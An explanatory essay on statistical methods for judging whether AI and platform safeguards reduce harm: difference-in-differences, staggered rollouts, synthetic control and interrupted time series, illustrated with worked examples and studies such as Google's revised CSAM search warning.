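A safeguard's estimated effect can depend on whether each country or each conversation counts equally. Baker and colleagues show this with the US states that expanded public health insurance in 2014. The expansion seems to have raised deaths among working-age adults by 0.1 per 100,000 when every county counts equally, but to have lowered them by 2.6 per 100,000 when counties are weighted by population. They offer these figures as a teaching example, not as the best estimates. A company that wants to know how much harm it prevented in total should weight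 each country by its number of conversations.

### What the method assumes

Difference-in-differences gives the right answer if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. This assumption is called parallel trends. We can't test it directly because we can't observe how the group that got the safeguard would have changed without it.

Difference-in-differences usually overstates a safeguard's effect when the company launches first in countries where harm has just spiked. Suppose the rate is normally 10 everywhere but jumps to 14 in a few countries by chance, and the company launches there first. When the rate returns to 10, the safeguard appears to have prevented 4, even if it did nothing. Ending the baseline before the company chose the countries removes some of this error. Choosing countries where harm is persistently high need not cause a problem, because lasting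 differences between countries cancel out.

The method also assumes that nobody reacts to the safeguard before it starts. If a company announces a block a month ahead and people rush to misuse the product while they can, the "before" figure is too high and the safeguard looks more effective than it is.

An analyst can check whether the two groups moved together before the launch. Passing this check is mildly reassuring, but it can't show that they would have kept moving together without the safeguard. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) repeats an example about children's heights. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13, then diverge because of puberty. An analyst who compared them before and after that age could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller. Similarly, an analyst could credit a safeguard with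 the effect of a new model that arrives in the same week and works better in the launch countries' languages.

The check can also miss a difference that existed before launch. Suppose a safeguard does nothing, but harm in the launch group has been drifting down relative to the comparison group, at a pace the check would detect half the time. If the data before and after launch are equally precise, the same drift will produce a false but statistically significant effect half the time, ten times the usual 5% error rate. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a modest drift went undetected 37% of the time even with 1,000 units. Keeping only the analyses that pass the check doesn't solve this. Some pass only because chance variation hid the drift, and that same variation distorts the estimated effect.

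Analysts have better options than a simple pass or fail:

- **Reverse the burden of proof.** *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) provides tests that a design passes only if the data show that earlier differences in trend were negligible. Applied to data from a 2004 study of policing and crime, they cast doubt on effects that had survived the usual check.
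- **Report how wrong the assumption would have to be.** Suppose the gap between the groups never changed by more than 1 per 100,000 between periods before launch. To explain away an effect of 4, the trends would have to diverge four times as much afterwards, leaving sampling error aside.
- **Use two comparison groups.** If harm would have grown faster than in one group and slower than in the other, the two estimates bracket the truth. With changes of 0 and +3 in the comparison groups and −3 in the launch group, the safeguard prevented between 3 and 6.

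### Growth forces a choice of scale

"Changed by the same amount" can mean the same number of incidents or the same percentage. When harm is growing and the groups differ in size, the choice between the two can reverse the conclusion.

| Weekly incidents | Before | After | Expected after, if both add the same number | Expected after, if both grow by the same percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch group | 100 | 150 | 120 | 200 |
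| Comparison group | 20 | 40 | | |

Incidents rose from 20 to 40 in the comparison group and from 100 to 150 in the launch group. If incidents in both groups would have risen by the same number without the safeguard, the launch group should have reached 120, and the safeguard seems to have added 30. If they would have risen by the same proportion, the launch group should have reached 200, and the safeguard seems to have prevented a quarter of those incidents.

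Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when an analyst can ignore this choice. Parallel trends holds on every scale only if the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its average, would have shifted in parallel. In other words, for every level y and without the safeguard:

change in the share of the launch group at or below y = change in the share of the comparison group at or below y

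They prove that this happens in essentially three cases. In the first, the launch was as good as random. In the second, the distribution of outcomes in each group would have stayed the same over time without the launch. In the third, the population is a mix of people who fit the first case and people who fit the second. A fast-growing product whose managers picked the launch countries is unlikely to fit any of these, so its analysts have to justify the scale they use.

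An analyst who labels each conversation as harmful or harmless still has to choose whether to compare the groups' rates by subtraction or by division. The two methods give the same expected rate only if the groups start at the same rate or the comparison group's rate doesn't change.

The best way to choose a scale is to look at what is driving the growth. More users usually multiply harm, which favors the proportional scale or, better, a rate per conversation. Suppose conversations doubled from 10 million to 20 million a week in the launch group and from 2 million to 4 million in the comparison group. Incidents per million conversations then fell from 10 to 7.5 in the launch group and stayed at 10 in the comparison group. Because the comparison group's rate did not change, the analyst finds a fall of a quarter whether subtracting or dividing. The absolute scale would suit a campaign that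 sends the same number of attempts to every country, whatever its size.

Earlier data can rule out a bad choice of scale. If incidents had previously risen from 50 to 100 in one group and from 10 to 20 in the other, that would fit the assumption that both groups change by the same percentage, but not by the same number of incidents. But Roth and Sant'Anna warn that several scales can fit the past data and still give different predictions.

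An impossible forecast is another warning. If a launch country had 20 incidents and the comparison group fell from 100 to 70, subtracting the same 30 incidents from the launch country gives a forecast of −10. Roth and Sant'Anna turned this idea into a formal test and tried it on US wages and minimum-wage laws. With 2007 as the starting year, the assumption that scale didn't matter implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. The test rejected the assumption for that starting year but not for 2010.

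A comparison group of similar size makes the problem much smaller. If the comparison group had gone from 90 to 180, the launch group's expected total would be 190 or 200, depending on the scale, and the safeguard would have prevented 40 or 50. The analyst should match groups on long-run averages, because matching on the last week before launch tends to pick countries that were having an unusual week, and their return to normal looks like a trend. The analyst should also state the chosen scale before launch and publish the results on both scales.

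### When the users change

Difference-in-differences can also go wrong when the people measured after launch are not the people measured before. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) gives the example of Napster, the music-sharing service. Early internet users were younger, richer and more technically skilled than those who came later. The later group included more households that would never have spent much on recordings, so comparing internet users' spending on music before and after Napster exaggerates how much Napster reduced it.

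The same thing can happen with a safeguard. Suppose established users produce 20 harmful conversations per 100,000 and newcomers produce 5. In the launch countries, newcomers grow from 20% to 60% of traffic, while the mix in the comparison countries stays the same. The launch countries' rate falls from 17 to 11 per 100,000 even if the safeguard does nothing, and a simple difference-in-differences estimate wrongly attributes that drop of 6 to the safeguard.

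The natural remedy is to compare established users with established users and newcomers with newcomers, then average the results. Sant'Anna and Xu show that a standard way of doing this can still be biased, because it takes the average over users from both periods:

bias = average effect on launch-group users from both periods − average effect on launch-group users after launch

Suppose the safeguard prevents 10 harmful conversations per 100,000 among established users and 2 per 100,000 among newcomers. With equal samples from each period, newcomers make up 40% of the pooled data, so the estimate is 6.8. But newcomers make up 60% of the people who used the product after launch, so the true average is 5.2. The bias would be zero if the safeguard worked equally well on both types of user.

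Their own estimator uses the mix of users after launch, much like reweighting results to a fixed traffic mix. It is less precise when the mix hasn't changed, especially if the effect varies a lot between users or the launch group is small. They also propose a test that compares the two estimates. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the changing mix affects the result.

Like reweighting, these corrections work only for characteristics the company records, and only if every type of user appears in both groups and both periods. An analyst should not correct for changes in the user population that the safeguard caused, such as the departure of people it banned.

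### Google's revised warning

Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. The old version mainly told people where to report such material. In February 2025 Google introduced a version that stresses the consequences of searching for this material and links to anonymous help for people who want to stop. Umbach and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the new warning compared with the old one.

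Eleven regions switched to the new warning on February 12. The researchers left out the United Kingdom, where the old warning already offered help, and South Korea, where Google had no treatment service to link to. That left Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. The comparison group was Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which have similar internet use, laws and help services.

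The data were a random sample of search sessions from January 17 to May 20, each with at least one search for abuse material. The sample had 696,653 sessions from the launch countries and 371,673 from the comparison countries. The outcome was whether the person made another such search later in the same session.

| Launch group | Comparison group | Check of earlier trends | Change in repeat searches, percentage points |
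|---|---|---|---|
| Nine countries | Five European countries | Passed (p = 0.33) | −3.8 (95% interval −5.0 to −2.6) |
| The five European launch countries | The same five countries | Passed (p = 0.33) | −5.6 (−6.9 to −4.3) |
| Main languages in five launch countries | Other languages in those countries, such as Spanish in the US | Failed (p < 0.05) | Not estimated |

The European result uses the same comparison countries and about half of the same launch sessions, so it does not independently confirm the overall result. It suggests that the effect varied a lot. If sessions count equally, a fall of 5.6 points in Europe and 3.8 overall implies a fall of only about 2 points in the other four countries. Either the new warning worked much better in Europe, or repeat searches were changing for other reasons that differed between countries.

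This affects the confidence interval, because the million sessions come from only 14 countries, and sessions in one country share its news, holidays and police campaigns. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, warn that standard intervals can be unreliable with few treated units or clusters, however large the total sample. Umbach and colleagues used the `did` software package but don't state whether they grouped sessions by country when they calculated their standard errors. The package's manual, *Treatment Effects with Multiple Periods and Groups* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2026), shows that the package does this only if the analyst asks.

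Suppose each country's repeat-search rate shifted over those months by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With nine countries against five, counted equally, the 95% interval for a fall of 3.8 points would run from about 0.2 to 7.4, even with unlimited sessions. Slightly larger shifts would widen the interval to include zero. Google could estimate the size of these shifts from its own logs.

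Economists disagree about whether to widen the interval in this way. Baker and colleagues grouped their insurance data by county, although states made the decisions, and they acknowledge that this choice is controversial. On the view that supports grouping by county, a shift that affects a whole state is a failure of parallel trends, and the analyst should ask how large a failure would overturn the result. Either approach would leave more doubt about Google's result than the published interval does.

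The check of earlier trends adds little, because it had only about three weeks of data from before the launch. Google deletes detailed search data after 90 days, and the researchers didn't agree on a comparison group until April 17, nine weeks after the launch. If repeat searches in the launch countries had been falling by half a point a week relative to the comparison countries, the drift would average about 3.8 points over 14 weeks, which is the whole estimated effect. The check could easily have missed such a drift, because with roughly 40,000 sessions a week in one group and 20,000 in the other, chance alone can move a weekly comparison by about a point.

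The timing of the effect is mixed evidence on whether the warning caused it. The effect leveled off about seven weeks after launch, whereas a steady drift would have kept growing. But it took about two weeks to become statistically significant, which is slow for a warning that people saw from the first day and that should act within minutes.

The comparison countries never had a warning of this kind. The study can still estimate the effect of switching from the old warning to the new one, but only if repeat searches would have followed the same trend in places with the old warning and places with none. The trends might differ if, for example, people gradually learn to ignore a warning. The old warning may also have given the groups different starting rates, which raises the problem of scale again.

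In the fifth week after launch, news events changed who was searching. Danish police had arrested a former politician over abuse material, and Austrian police had cracked down on gangs who called themselves "pedo-hunters" and attacked gay men. Umbach and colleagues think curious readers made a single search that Google's classifier mistook for an attempt to find abuse material. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sessions normally include a repeat search. Adding 200 news readers who search once lowers the share with a repeat search from 40% to 33%, although nobody looking for abuse material has changed their behavior. The drop occurred in the comparison group, so it made the new warning look less effective than it was.

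The outcome also doesn't distinguish someone who gives up from someone who closes the page and opens another search engine. People who stop coming back on later days disappear from the data altogether, and if those who stay are the most persistent, the repeat rate could rise because the warning worked. Only 0.73% of launch-group sessions included a click on a link to help, so if the 3.8-point fall is real, most of the people who account for it stopped searching without using the links.

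The new warning probably reduced repeat searches within a session, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the interval of 2.6 to 5.0 points suggests. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies launch future warnings in a way that allows a randomized trial. Google could have run one by keeping the old warning for a random half of searchers in the nine countries for a few weeks.

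## Check a staggered rollout for the errors it invites

Google switched every region to its new warning on the same day, so anything else that changed in those regions around then could be mistaken for an effect of the warning. A company gets better evidence if it launches a safeguard in some countries in March, others in April and others in May. If harm falls after each launch, and only in the countries that have just launched, any other cause would have to coincide with the launches three times. The countries still waiting serve as the comparison, as in a stepped-wedge design, but here the launch order isn't randomized.

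Analysts usually study such a staggered rollout with a regression called two-way fixed effects. It gives each country its own constant level of harm, gives each month a shift that all countries share, and estimates one number for the safeguard's effect. That number can have the wrong size or the wrong sign, even if harm would have followed parallel trends in every country without the safeguard.

### When a launched group serves as the comparison

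Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, shows that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all possible comparisons between two groups over two periods. Some of these compare countries that have just launched the safeguard with countries that launched it earlier. These comparisons subtract the change in the earlier countries, including any change in the safeguard's effect there.

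Suppose that without the safeguard, harm would stay at 30 per 100,000 conversations in every country. The safeguard launches in the early countries in month 2 and in the late ones in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Change, month 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading safeguard, early countries | 30 | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Fading safeguard, late countries | 30 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Strengthening safeguard, early countries | 30 | 26 | 20 | −6 |
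| Strengthening safeguard, late countries | 30 | 30 | 26 | −4 |

The fading safeguard prevents 10 harmful conversations per 100,000 in its first month but only 4 in its second, because attackers adapt. When the late countries get it, their rate falls by 10, while the rate in the early countries rises by 6 as the effect fades. Subtracting the early countries' change from the late countries' change gives −10 − 6 = −16, which exaggerates the true effect of −10 by 60%. The strengthening safeguard prevents 4 in its first month and 10 in its second, perhaps because bans accumulate. The same comparison then gives −4 − (−6) = +2, which makes a useful safeguard look harmful.

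The regression averages this bad comparison with a good one, which compares the early countries with the late ones before the late ones launch. With two groups of equal size, its estimate for the fading safeguard is −13, although the average of the three monthly effects is −8. For the strengthening safeguard, the estimate is −1 instead of −6. If the data covered two more months and the strengthening safeguard's effect kept growing by 6 a month, the estimate would be +0.5, even though the safeguard prevented between 4 and 22 harmful conversations per 100,000 in every month it was on.

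Adding a third group of the same size that never launches the safeguard and stays at 30 makes these errors smaller. The three-month regression then gives −10 for the fading safeguard and −4 for the strengthening one. Both estimates are still wrong because, in this layout, the regression gives no weight to the early countries' second month with the safeguard, when the effect has changed.

Such errors also occur in real data. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied 2,813 patients who went into hospital at different times. The standard regression suggested that a hospital stay lowered patients' out-of-pocket medical spending and raised their earnings. When Abraham and Sun estimated the effect separately for each group of patients, a stay appeared to raise spending and lower earnings.

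The regression does give a sensible average if the effect differs between groups but never changes over time. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) calls constant effects over time "often implausible", especially so for a safeguard whose targets learn. An analyst can check for changing effects with the software described in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019). It lists each comparison and its weight. If comparisons with groups that already have the safeguard give very different estimates from the rest, the effect is probably changing.

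### Estimate each launch group separately

The repair is to choose the comparisons deliberately. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, do this in two steps. They first put everyone who started in the same period into one group and estimate that group's effect in each later period:

effect on a group in month t = (group's rate in month t − group's rate in the month before its launch) − (the same change in groups that have not launched by month t)

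Then they average these effects, for instance by time since launch. Suppose a third group of countries still doesn't have the safeguard in month 3, and its rate is 30. For the fading safeguard, the effect on the early countries is −10 in month 2 and −4 in month 3, and the effect on the late countries is −10 in month 3. The average is therefore −10 in the first month after launch and −4 in the second. These are the correct effects, and they show the safeguard wearing off, which a single overall average would hide.

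The comparison group can be countries that will never launch or all those that haven't launched yet. Including the countries still waiting gives more data, but it requires that nobody there is already reacting to the coming launch. Abraham and Sun's method is similar, but its later version compares each launch group only with units that never launch, as *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) explains. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to a real AI rollout, though not of a safeguard. It studies software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times.

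Averages by time since launch can mislead because later groups have fewer months of data. Suppose the safeguard steadily prevents 10 incidents a month in the early countries and 4 in the late ones. The average effect is −7 in the first month after launch, when both groups have data, and −10 in the second, when only the early countries do. The safeguard seems to get stronger only because the late countries have dropped out of the average. Plotting each group separately shows that the effect is constant in both.

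The check for earlier trends needs the same treatment. Analysts often run a version of the standard regression with a separate coefficient for each month before and after launch, then look for a trend in the months before launch. Abraham and Sun found that the pre-launch coefficients can pick up effects from after launch, so the regression can show a pre-launch trend that didn't exist.

### What no estimator repairs

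Clean comparisons still depend on parallel trends. Callaway and Sant'Anna found that higher minimum wages reduced teenage employment in the United States, while a standard regression with regional adjustments showed no such effect. But when they tested for parallel trends, they found evidence against them, even after adjusting for differences between places, and they advise interpreting the result with care.

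**Choosing the rollout order by risk can bias the estimate.** Companies have good reasons to launch a safeguard first where they expect the most harm, but they may then leave until last the countries where they expect harm to fall anyway. Suppose the safeguard cuts the rate in the launch countries from 12 to 8, while the rate in the waiting countries falls from 8 to 5 for other reasons. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −1 instead of −4. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) studies how such forward-looking choices affect parallel trends. In one of its models, where treatment is irreversible, some units never start it because they would do relatively well without it later.

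The warning signs are a rate that was already changing before launch, or effects that shrink with each new wave of countries. Shrinking effects need not mean the estimates are biased. If the company launched first where the safeguard would help most, the early estimates are right for those countries and too optimistic for the rest. The company should keep the risk scores it used and compare countries with similar scores that launched at different dates. Choosing the launch order by lottery would be better. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that with random launch dates even the standard estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average effect, though the company may want a different average.

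In a staggered rollout, users in the waiting countries can learn from the first launch that the safeguard is coming, and some may rush to misuse the product before it arrives. Suppose the rate of harm falls from 12 to 9 in the launch countries, while the rush raises it from 12 to 14 in the waiting countries. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimate of −5, although the safeguard lowered the rate by only 3. The analyst would see harm jump in the waiting countries soon after the first launch or announcement, or in each country shortly before its own launch date.

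Moving the baseline back to before the announcement corrects the launch group's starting rate, but it doesn't remove the rush from the comparison group. To remove it, the analyst must either use countries with no launch planned or, if the rush happens only in the last weeks before a launch, leave those weeks out for each waiting country. A company can prevent much of the problem by keeping the schedule private. Abraham and Sun consider it plausible to assume that people don't react early when they don't know their future treatment.

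**A model upgrade bundled with the launch.** If each country gets a new model on the same day as the safeguard, staggering the launch dates can't separate their effects. One sign of this problem is an improvement in harms that the safeguard doesn't target. If the model becomes less willing to help with fraud when a biology filter launches, the upgrade is a likely cause. An upgrade that reaches all countries on one date is less of a problem, but its effect cancels out when countries are compared only if it changes harm by the same amount with and without the safeguard. The best remedy is to launch the two separately, at least in some countries. Otherwise, the company can replay stored conversations with the safeguard on and off.

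A triple difference uses people the safeguard doesn't cover as an extra comparison. Suppose a company launches an age restriction together with a new model, and harm falls by 6 among minors and 4 among adults, relative to other countries. If the new model affects both age groups equally, the restriction prevented 2. *Three's a crowd* (2026) warns that the treatment may also affect the extra comparison group. It discusses a study of American driver's licenses that were redesigned to make it easier to check the ages of people under 21. The study used older teenagers in the same state as a comparison, but friends and shopkeepers might have changed their behavior too. If minors in the AI example borrow adults' accounts and raise the adult rate by 1, adult harm falls by only 3, and the restriction seems to have prevented 3 instead of 2.

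**The rollout ends with no untreated group.** Once the last countries launch, the company can no longer estimate the safeguard's effect by comparing launched countries with untreated ones. If four waves of countries launch in months 2, 3, 4 and 5, this comparison gives only six monthly effects, with three for the first wave, two for the second, one for the third and none for the last. If attackers need six months to find a way around the safeguard, these estimates end too early to detect it. The group-by-group estimates stop at month 4, but the standard regression can still use later months, with already-launched groups as the comparison. The company has to solve this in advance, by leaving a longer gap before the last wave or keeping a small holdout.

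**Too few groups can produce false positives.** Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife*, tested Callaway and Sant'Anna's method on real data about women's earnings, pretending that some US states had passed a law. Because the laws were imaginary, a test at the usual 5% level should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. When one state adopted the law early and one adopted it late, among 8 to 32 states, the method's own intervals gave false positives 30% to 40% of the time.

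Karim and colleagues propose the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one state at a time and measures how far the estimate moves. It reduced the false alarms to between 9% and 16%. With three early and three late states among 16, it reduced them from 12% to the correct 5%. The standard error comes from this formula, where H is the number of clusters, such as states or countries:

standard error = √[(H − 1)/H × sum of (estimate without one cluster − full estimate)²]

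Suppose a safeguard launched across eight countries has an estimated effect of −4. The jackknife re-estimates the effect leaving out one country at a time. Leaving out any of seven countries moves the estimate by 0.3, but leaving out the eighth moves it by 2.5, so one country accounts for most of the apparent success. The resulting standard error is about 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to +2. Dividing each country into regions doesn't help much if all its regions launch together. With only one country in each wave, the jackknife can fail completely, because leaving out the only country that hasn't launched removes every comparison.

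### How large a violation would overturn the result

When the data cover several months after launch, it takes more care to work out how wrong the parallel trends assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) limits how much violations after launch can differ from those before it, then calculates the range of effects consistent with the data under that limit.

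One version starts from the largest monthly change in the gap between the groups before launch. After launch, the trends can diverge each month by up to that amount, or by a chosen multiple of it. If the largest earlier change was again 1 per 100,000, and the estimated effect is −4 in each of three months, the ranges without sampling error are:

| Month after launch | Range at the earlier maximum | Multiple at which the effect could be zero |
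|---|---|---|
| First | −5 to −3 | 4 |
| Second | −6 to −2 | 2 |
| Third | −7 to −1 | 1.3 |

The ranges widen because the differences between the groups can keep growing. The same estimate is therefore much less certain in the third month than in the first, which matters for a safeguard whose benefit builds slowly.

Another version suits a steady drift. Suppose harm in the launch countries had already been falling by 0.5 a month relative to the others. If that had continued, it would explain 1.5 of the fall by the third month, leaving an effect of −2.5. The analyst then allows the drift to speed up or slow down by up to 0.3 each month. The deviations could add up to 1.8 by the third month (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9), which puts the effect between −4.3 and −0.7. If the drift could change by about 0.42 each month, the range would include zero.

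*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies both versions to the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program. The expansion seems to have raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points. Under the first version, that conclusion holds until the violations of parallel trends after the expansion are about 1.5 to 2 times the largest one before it.

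Whether a multiple of 2 is reassuring depends on what happened before launch. If the earlier months were quiet and a new model arrived with the safeguard, the largest earlier change is a poor guide to how far the trends could diverge afterwards. A short history is also a poor guide, since it may not include a bad month. In a staggered rollout, it is also better to calculate the bounds separately for each launch group, because the comparison group shrinks as more countries launch, and an average across launch groups mixes different violations.

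### New methods for drift and interference

Several methods from 2026 deal with problems that the standard assumptions exclude. One such problem is drift after a randomized test ends. A company might run a holdout for a month, give everyone the safeguard, and then want to know its effect after a year. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate untreated population to estimate what would have happened to the control group if it had stayed without the safeguard. The method allows the two populations to start at different levels of harm and to differ in ways that nobody recorded.

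The method needs proxies, which are recorded variables that carry enough information about the hidden differences. For online experiments, Park and colleagues suggest proxies such as network delays and past use of unrelated features. The method also assumes that the two populations overlap, that similar people would follow parallel trends once the hidden differences are taken into account, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Attackers who swap accounts would break this last assumption, and they may also fake their usage history.

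The researchers tested the method on simulated data and a partly synthetic Alzheimer's trial. In the trial, its bias was −0.005, while three existing methods had biases between −0.5 and −0.9. But they generated the outcomes and made sure one of the proxies met its main requirement, so the test shows how well the method works when that requirement is met.

Interference, where a launch in one place changes the rate in another, causes a different error. Suppose a safeguard lowers the rate by 4 in the launch countries but sends some attackers to equally large waiting countries, where the rate rises by 1. Difference-in-differences then estimates a reduction of 5, but the net reduction is only 3. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (Tagawa, 2026) separates the effect of a place's own launch from the effect of launches elsewhere. To use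 this method, the analyst has to state in advance how each place's exposure depends on launches elsewhere, and each relevant level of exposure must include some places that never launch.

Tagawa applied this to US community health centers, treating counties within 75 miles of a center as exposed, and estimated that the centers reduced deaths partly through such spillovers. Distance is a reasonable guide to who can visit a clinic but a poor guide to AI misuse, because someone blocked in one country can use an account in any other. If every country still waiting for the launch is equally exposed, there is no unexposed group left for estimating what would have happened without it.

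*Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) models outcomes that can spread through a known network, a form of interference, while hidden causes also change over time. It uses data from 3,014 US counties to estimate the effect of every county passing 30% COVID vaccination compared with none doing so. The estimated reduction in the share of county-weeks with more than two deaths per 100,000 people was about 5 percentage points in the model with interference and 1 point in the model without it. Paschalidis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test predictions for policies that never happened, so nobody can check which estimate is closer to the truth. The interference they estimated was also stronger than their mathematical guarantees allow.

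Their model fits most safeguards poorly because it assumes one constant effect, which rules out attackers who adapt. It also assumes that nobody chooses the treatment in response to the outcomes, as a company does when it launches a safeguard first where harm is rising. None of these three studies tested its method on a deployed AI safeguard. For now, a company could try these methods on past launches where a randomized holdout provides the right answer, then use them to see how much its estimate depends on the usual assumptions.

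## Judge a safeguard that reached everyone on one day

When a company switches on a safeguard for everyone at once, as it often does in an emergency, evaluators can't compare against countries still waiting for it, as they could in a staggered rollout. They can instead estimate what would have happened without the safeguard, using either past measurements of the harm (an interrupted time series) or a blend of other series that the safeguard didn't affect (synthetic control).

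### Extend the earlier trend

An interrupted time series compares the rate of harm after launch with a continuation of its earlier trend. The usual equation is:

rate in week t = a + b × t + c × (0 before launch, 1 after) + d × (weeks since launch) + error

Here a is the starting level, b is the trend before launch, c is the jump at launch and d is the change in slope after launch.

Suppose harm starts at 10 per 100,000 conversations and rises by 0.2 a week. After 20 weeks it has reached 14, and the company launches a classifier. The rate drops at once to 11 (c = −3), then rises by only 0.1 a week (d = −0.1). Ten weeks after launch the rate is 12. It would have reached 16 on the old trend, so the classifier is preventing 4 per 100,000. Comparing the average before launch (12) with the average after it (11.5) would have shown a drop of only 0.5.

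In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) write that the method suits a measure with a clearly defined start. They also say that proposing the shape of the effect in advance is essential but often omitted. A classifier should produce a jump within hours, while bans may change the slope of the trend as they accumulate.

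Some launches have an obvious date. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) looked for a jump or a change of slope in the mood of a Reddit community about AI companions on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. The date is harder to choose when a feature is tested on some users first. The site in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) had started A/B tests of its AI feature about six months before the full launch, so the researchers dated the change from the first tests. If a company quietly tries a safeguard on a growing share of users before announcing it, the measured outcome changes gradually, and the jump on the announcement date understates the effect.

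The series before launch also has to be long, because neighboring days resemble each other. If the correlation between one day's deviation from the trend and the next day's is 0.5, then 90 days give about as precise an estimate of the average as 30 independent days would. The trend also has to be one that could have continued. If an analyst fits a straight line to the steep part of a fad, the projection will soon exceed the number of people who could be users.

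### Blend series that the safeguard didn't touch

Synthetic control drops the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The analyst collects unaffected series, called the donor pool, and finds the weighted average of them that best matches the harm before launch:

counterfactual in week t = w₁ × donor 1 in week t + w₂ × donor 2 in week t + …

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In this invented example, two donors with equal weights match the target harm exactly for four weeks.

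| Rate per 100,000 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target harm | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Donor 1 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Donor 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Half of each | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 16 |

The blend rises to 16 after launch and the target harm is at 12, so the estimated effect is −4. A real analysis needs far more than four weeks, because with many donors and few weeks, some blend will fit the target harm by luck and then diverge from it.

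For a safeguard that reached every user, the donors might be other harms on the same product or the same harm on other companies' products. Displacement can distort a donor just as it distorts waiting countries. If blocked users move to a competitor and raise donor 1 from 12 to 14 in week 5, the estimate of 4 is too high by 1.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, applied the method to a law. On April 28, 2025, the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large site for such images, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied the sections for fake or AI-made images on three other sites, using each site's other pornographic sections as donors.

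On Website A, the fakes section got 737 more posts a week than its blend. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeated the analysis, treating each donor in turn as if it were the treated section. Of the 27 sections, the fakes section diverged most from its blend, relative to how well the blend had fitted beforehand, which gives a p-value of 1 in 27, or 0.037. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, the gap was 3,294 posts a week. It was also the most extreme, but only ten sections were usable, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10.

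The timing is harder to interpret. The two events came too close together to separate their effects, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat them as one. On Website A, the gap began to open in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. When they moved the start date back to March 16, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, they got a similar gap of 763. This shows that the increase doesn't depend on the later start date, but it doesn't show what started the increase. 4chan was down from April 14 to 25 and came back three days before the vote.

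The donor sections may also be a poor comparison. If AI image tools were spreading anyway, the AI sections would have outgrown the donors without any law or shutdown. That growth could account for the increase and even hide a deterrent effect. The study is good evidence that the AI sections stayed busy, but weaker evidence that the law and the shutdown led people to them.

### A launch at the peak of a crisis

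Companies often launch a safeguard just after a harm has spiked, and the fall that follows can be mistaken for the safeguard's effect, as it can in difference-in-differences. Ordinary variation is enough to cause such a fall, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a weekly rate is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and each week is independent of the others. If a company launches a safeguard whenever the rate passes 12, the rate in the launch week averages 12.7. The next week it averages 10, a fall of 21%, even if the safeguard does nothing.

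An interrupted time series can make this worse, because it treats the run-up to the spike as the trend before the safeguard. The analyst then extends that rise past the launch date and compares it with a harm that was about to subside anyway. News coverage adds to the run-up, since curious people learn from it what the product can do and lose interest when the coverage stops.

Earlier spikes that the company ignored are the best guide to how quickly this one would have passed without the safeguard. If those spikes usually fell by a fifth within a week, only a larger or faster fall is evidence that the safeguard worked.

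### Try false launch dates

A more general check is to run the same analysis on dates when nothing launched. If large effects often appear on those dates, a large effect at the real launch is weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies such a change on Weibo, a Chinese social network whose users can attach corrections to misleading posts. On May 7, 2025, Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan for approved corrections. The researchers fitted a trend to daily comments on the corrections over the previous 90 days and extended it over the next 90. Comments rose from 124 a day to 146, but the trend predicted 382. The estimated effect is therefore a 61.7% fall relative to the trend, with a 90% interval from 39% to 74%.

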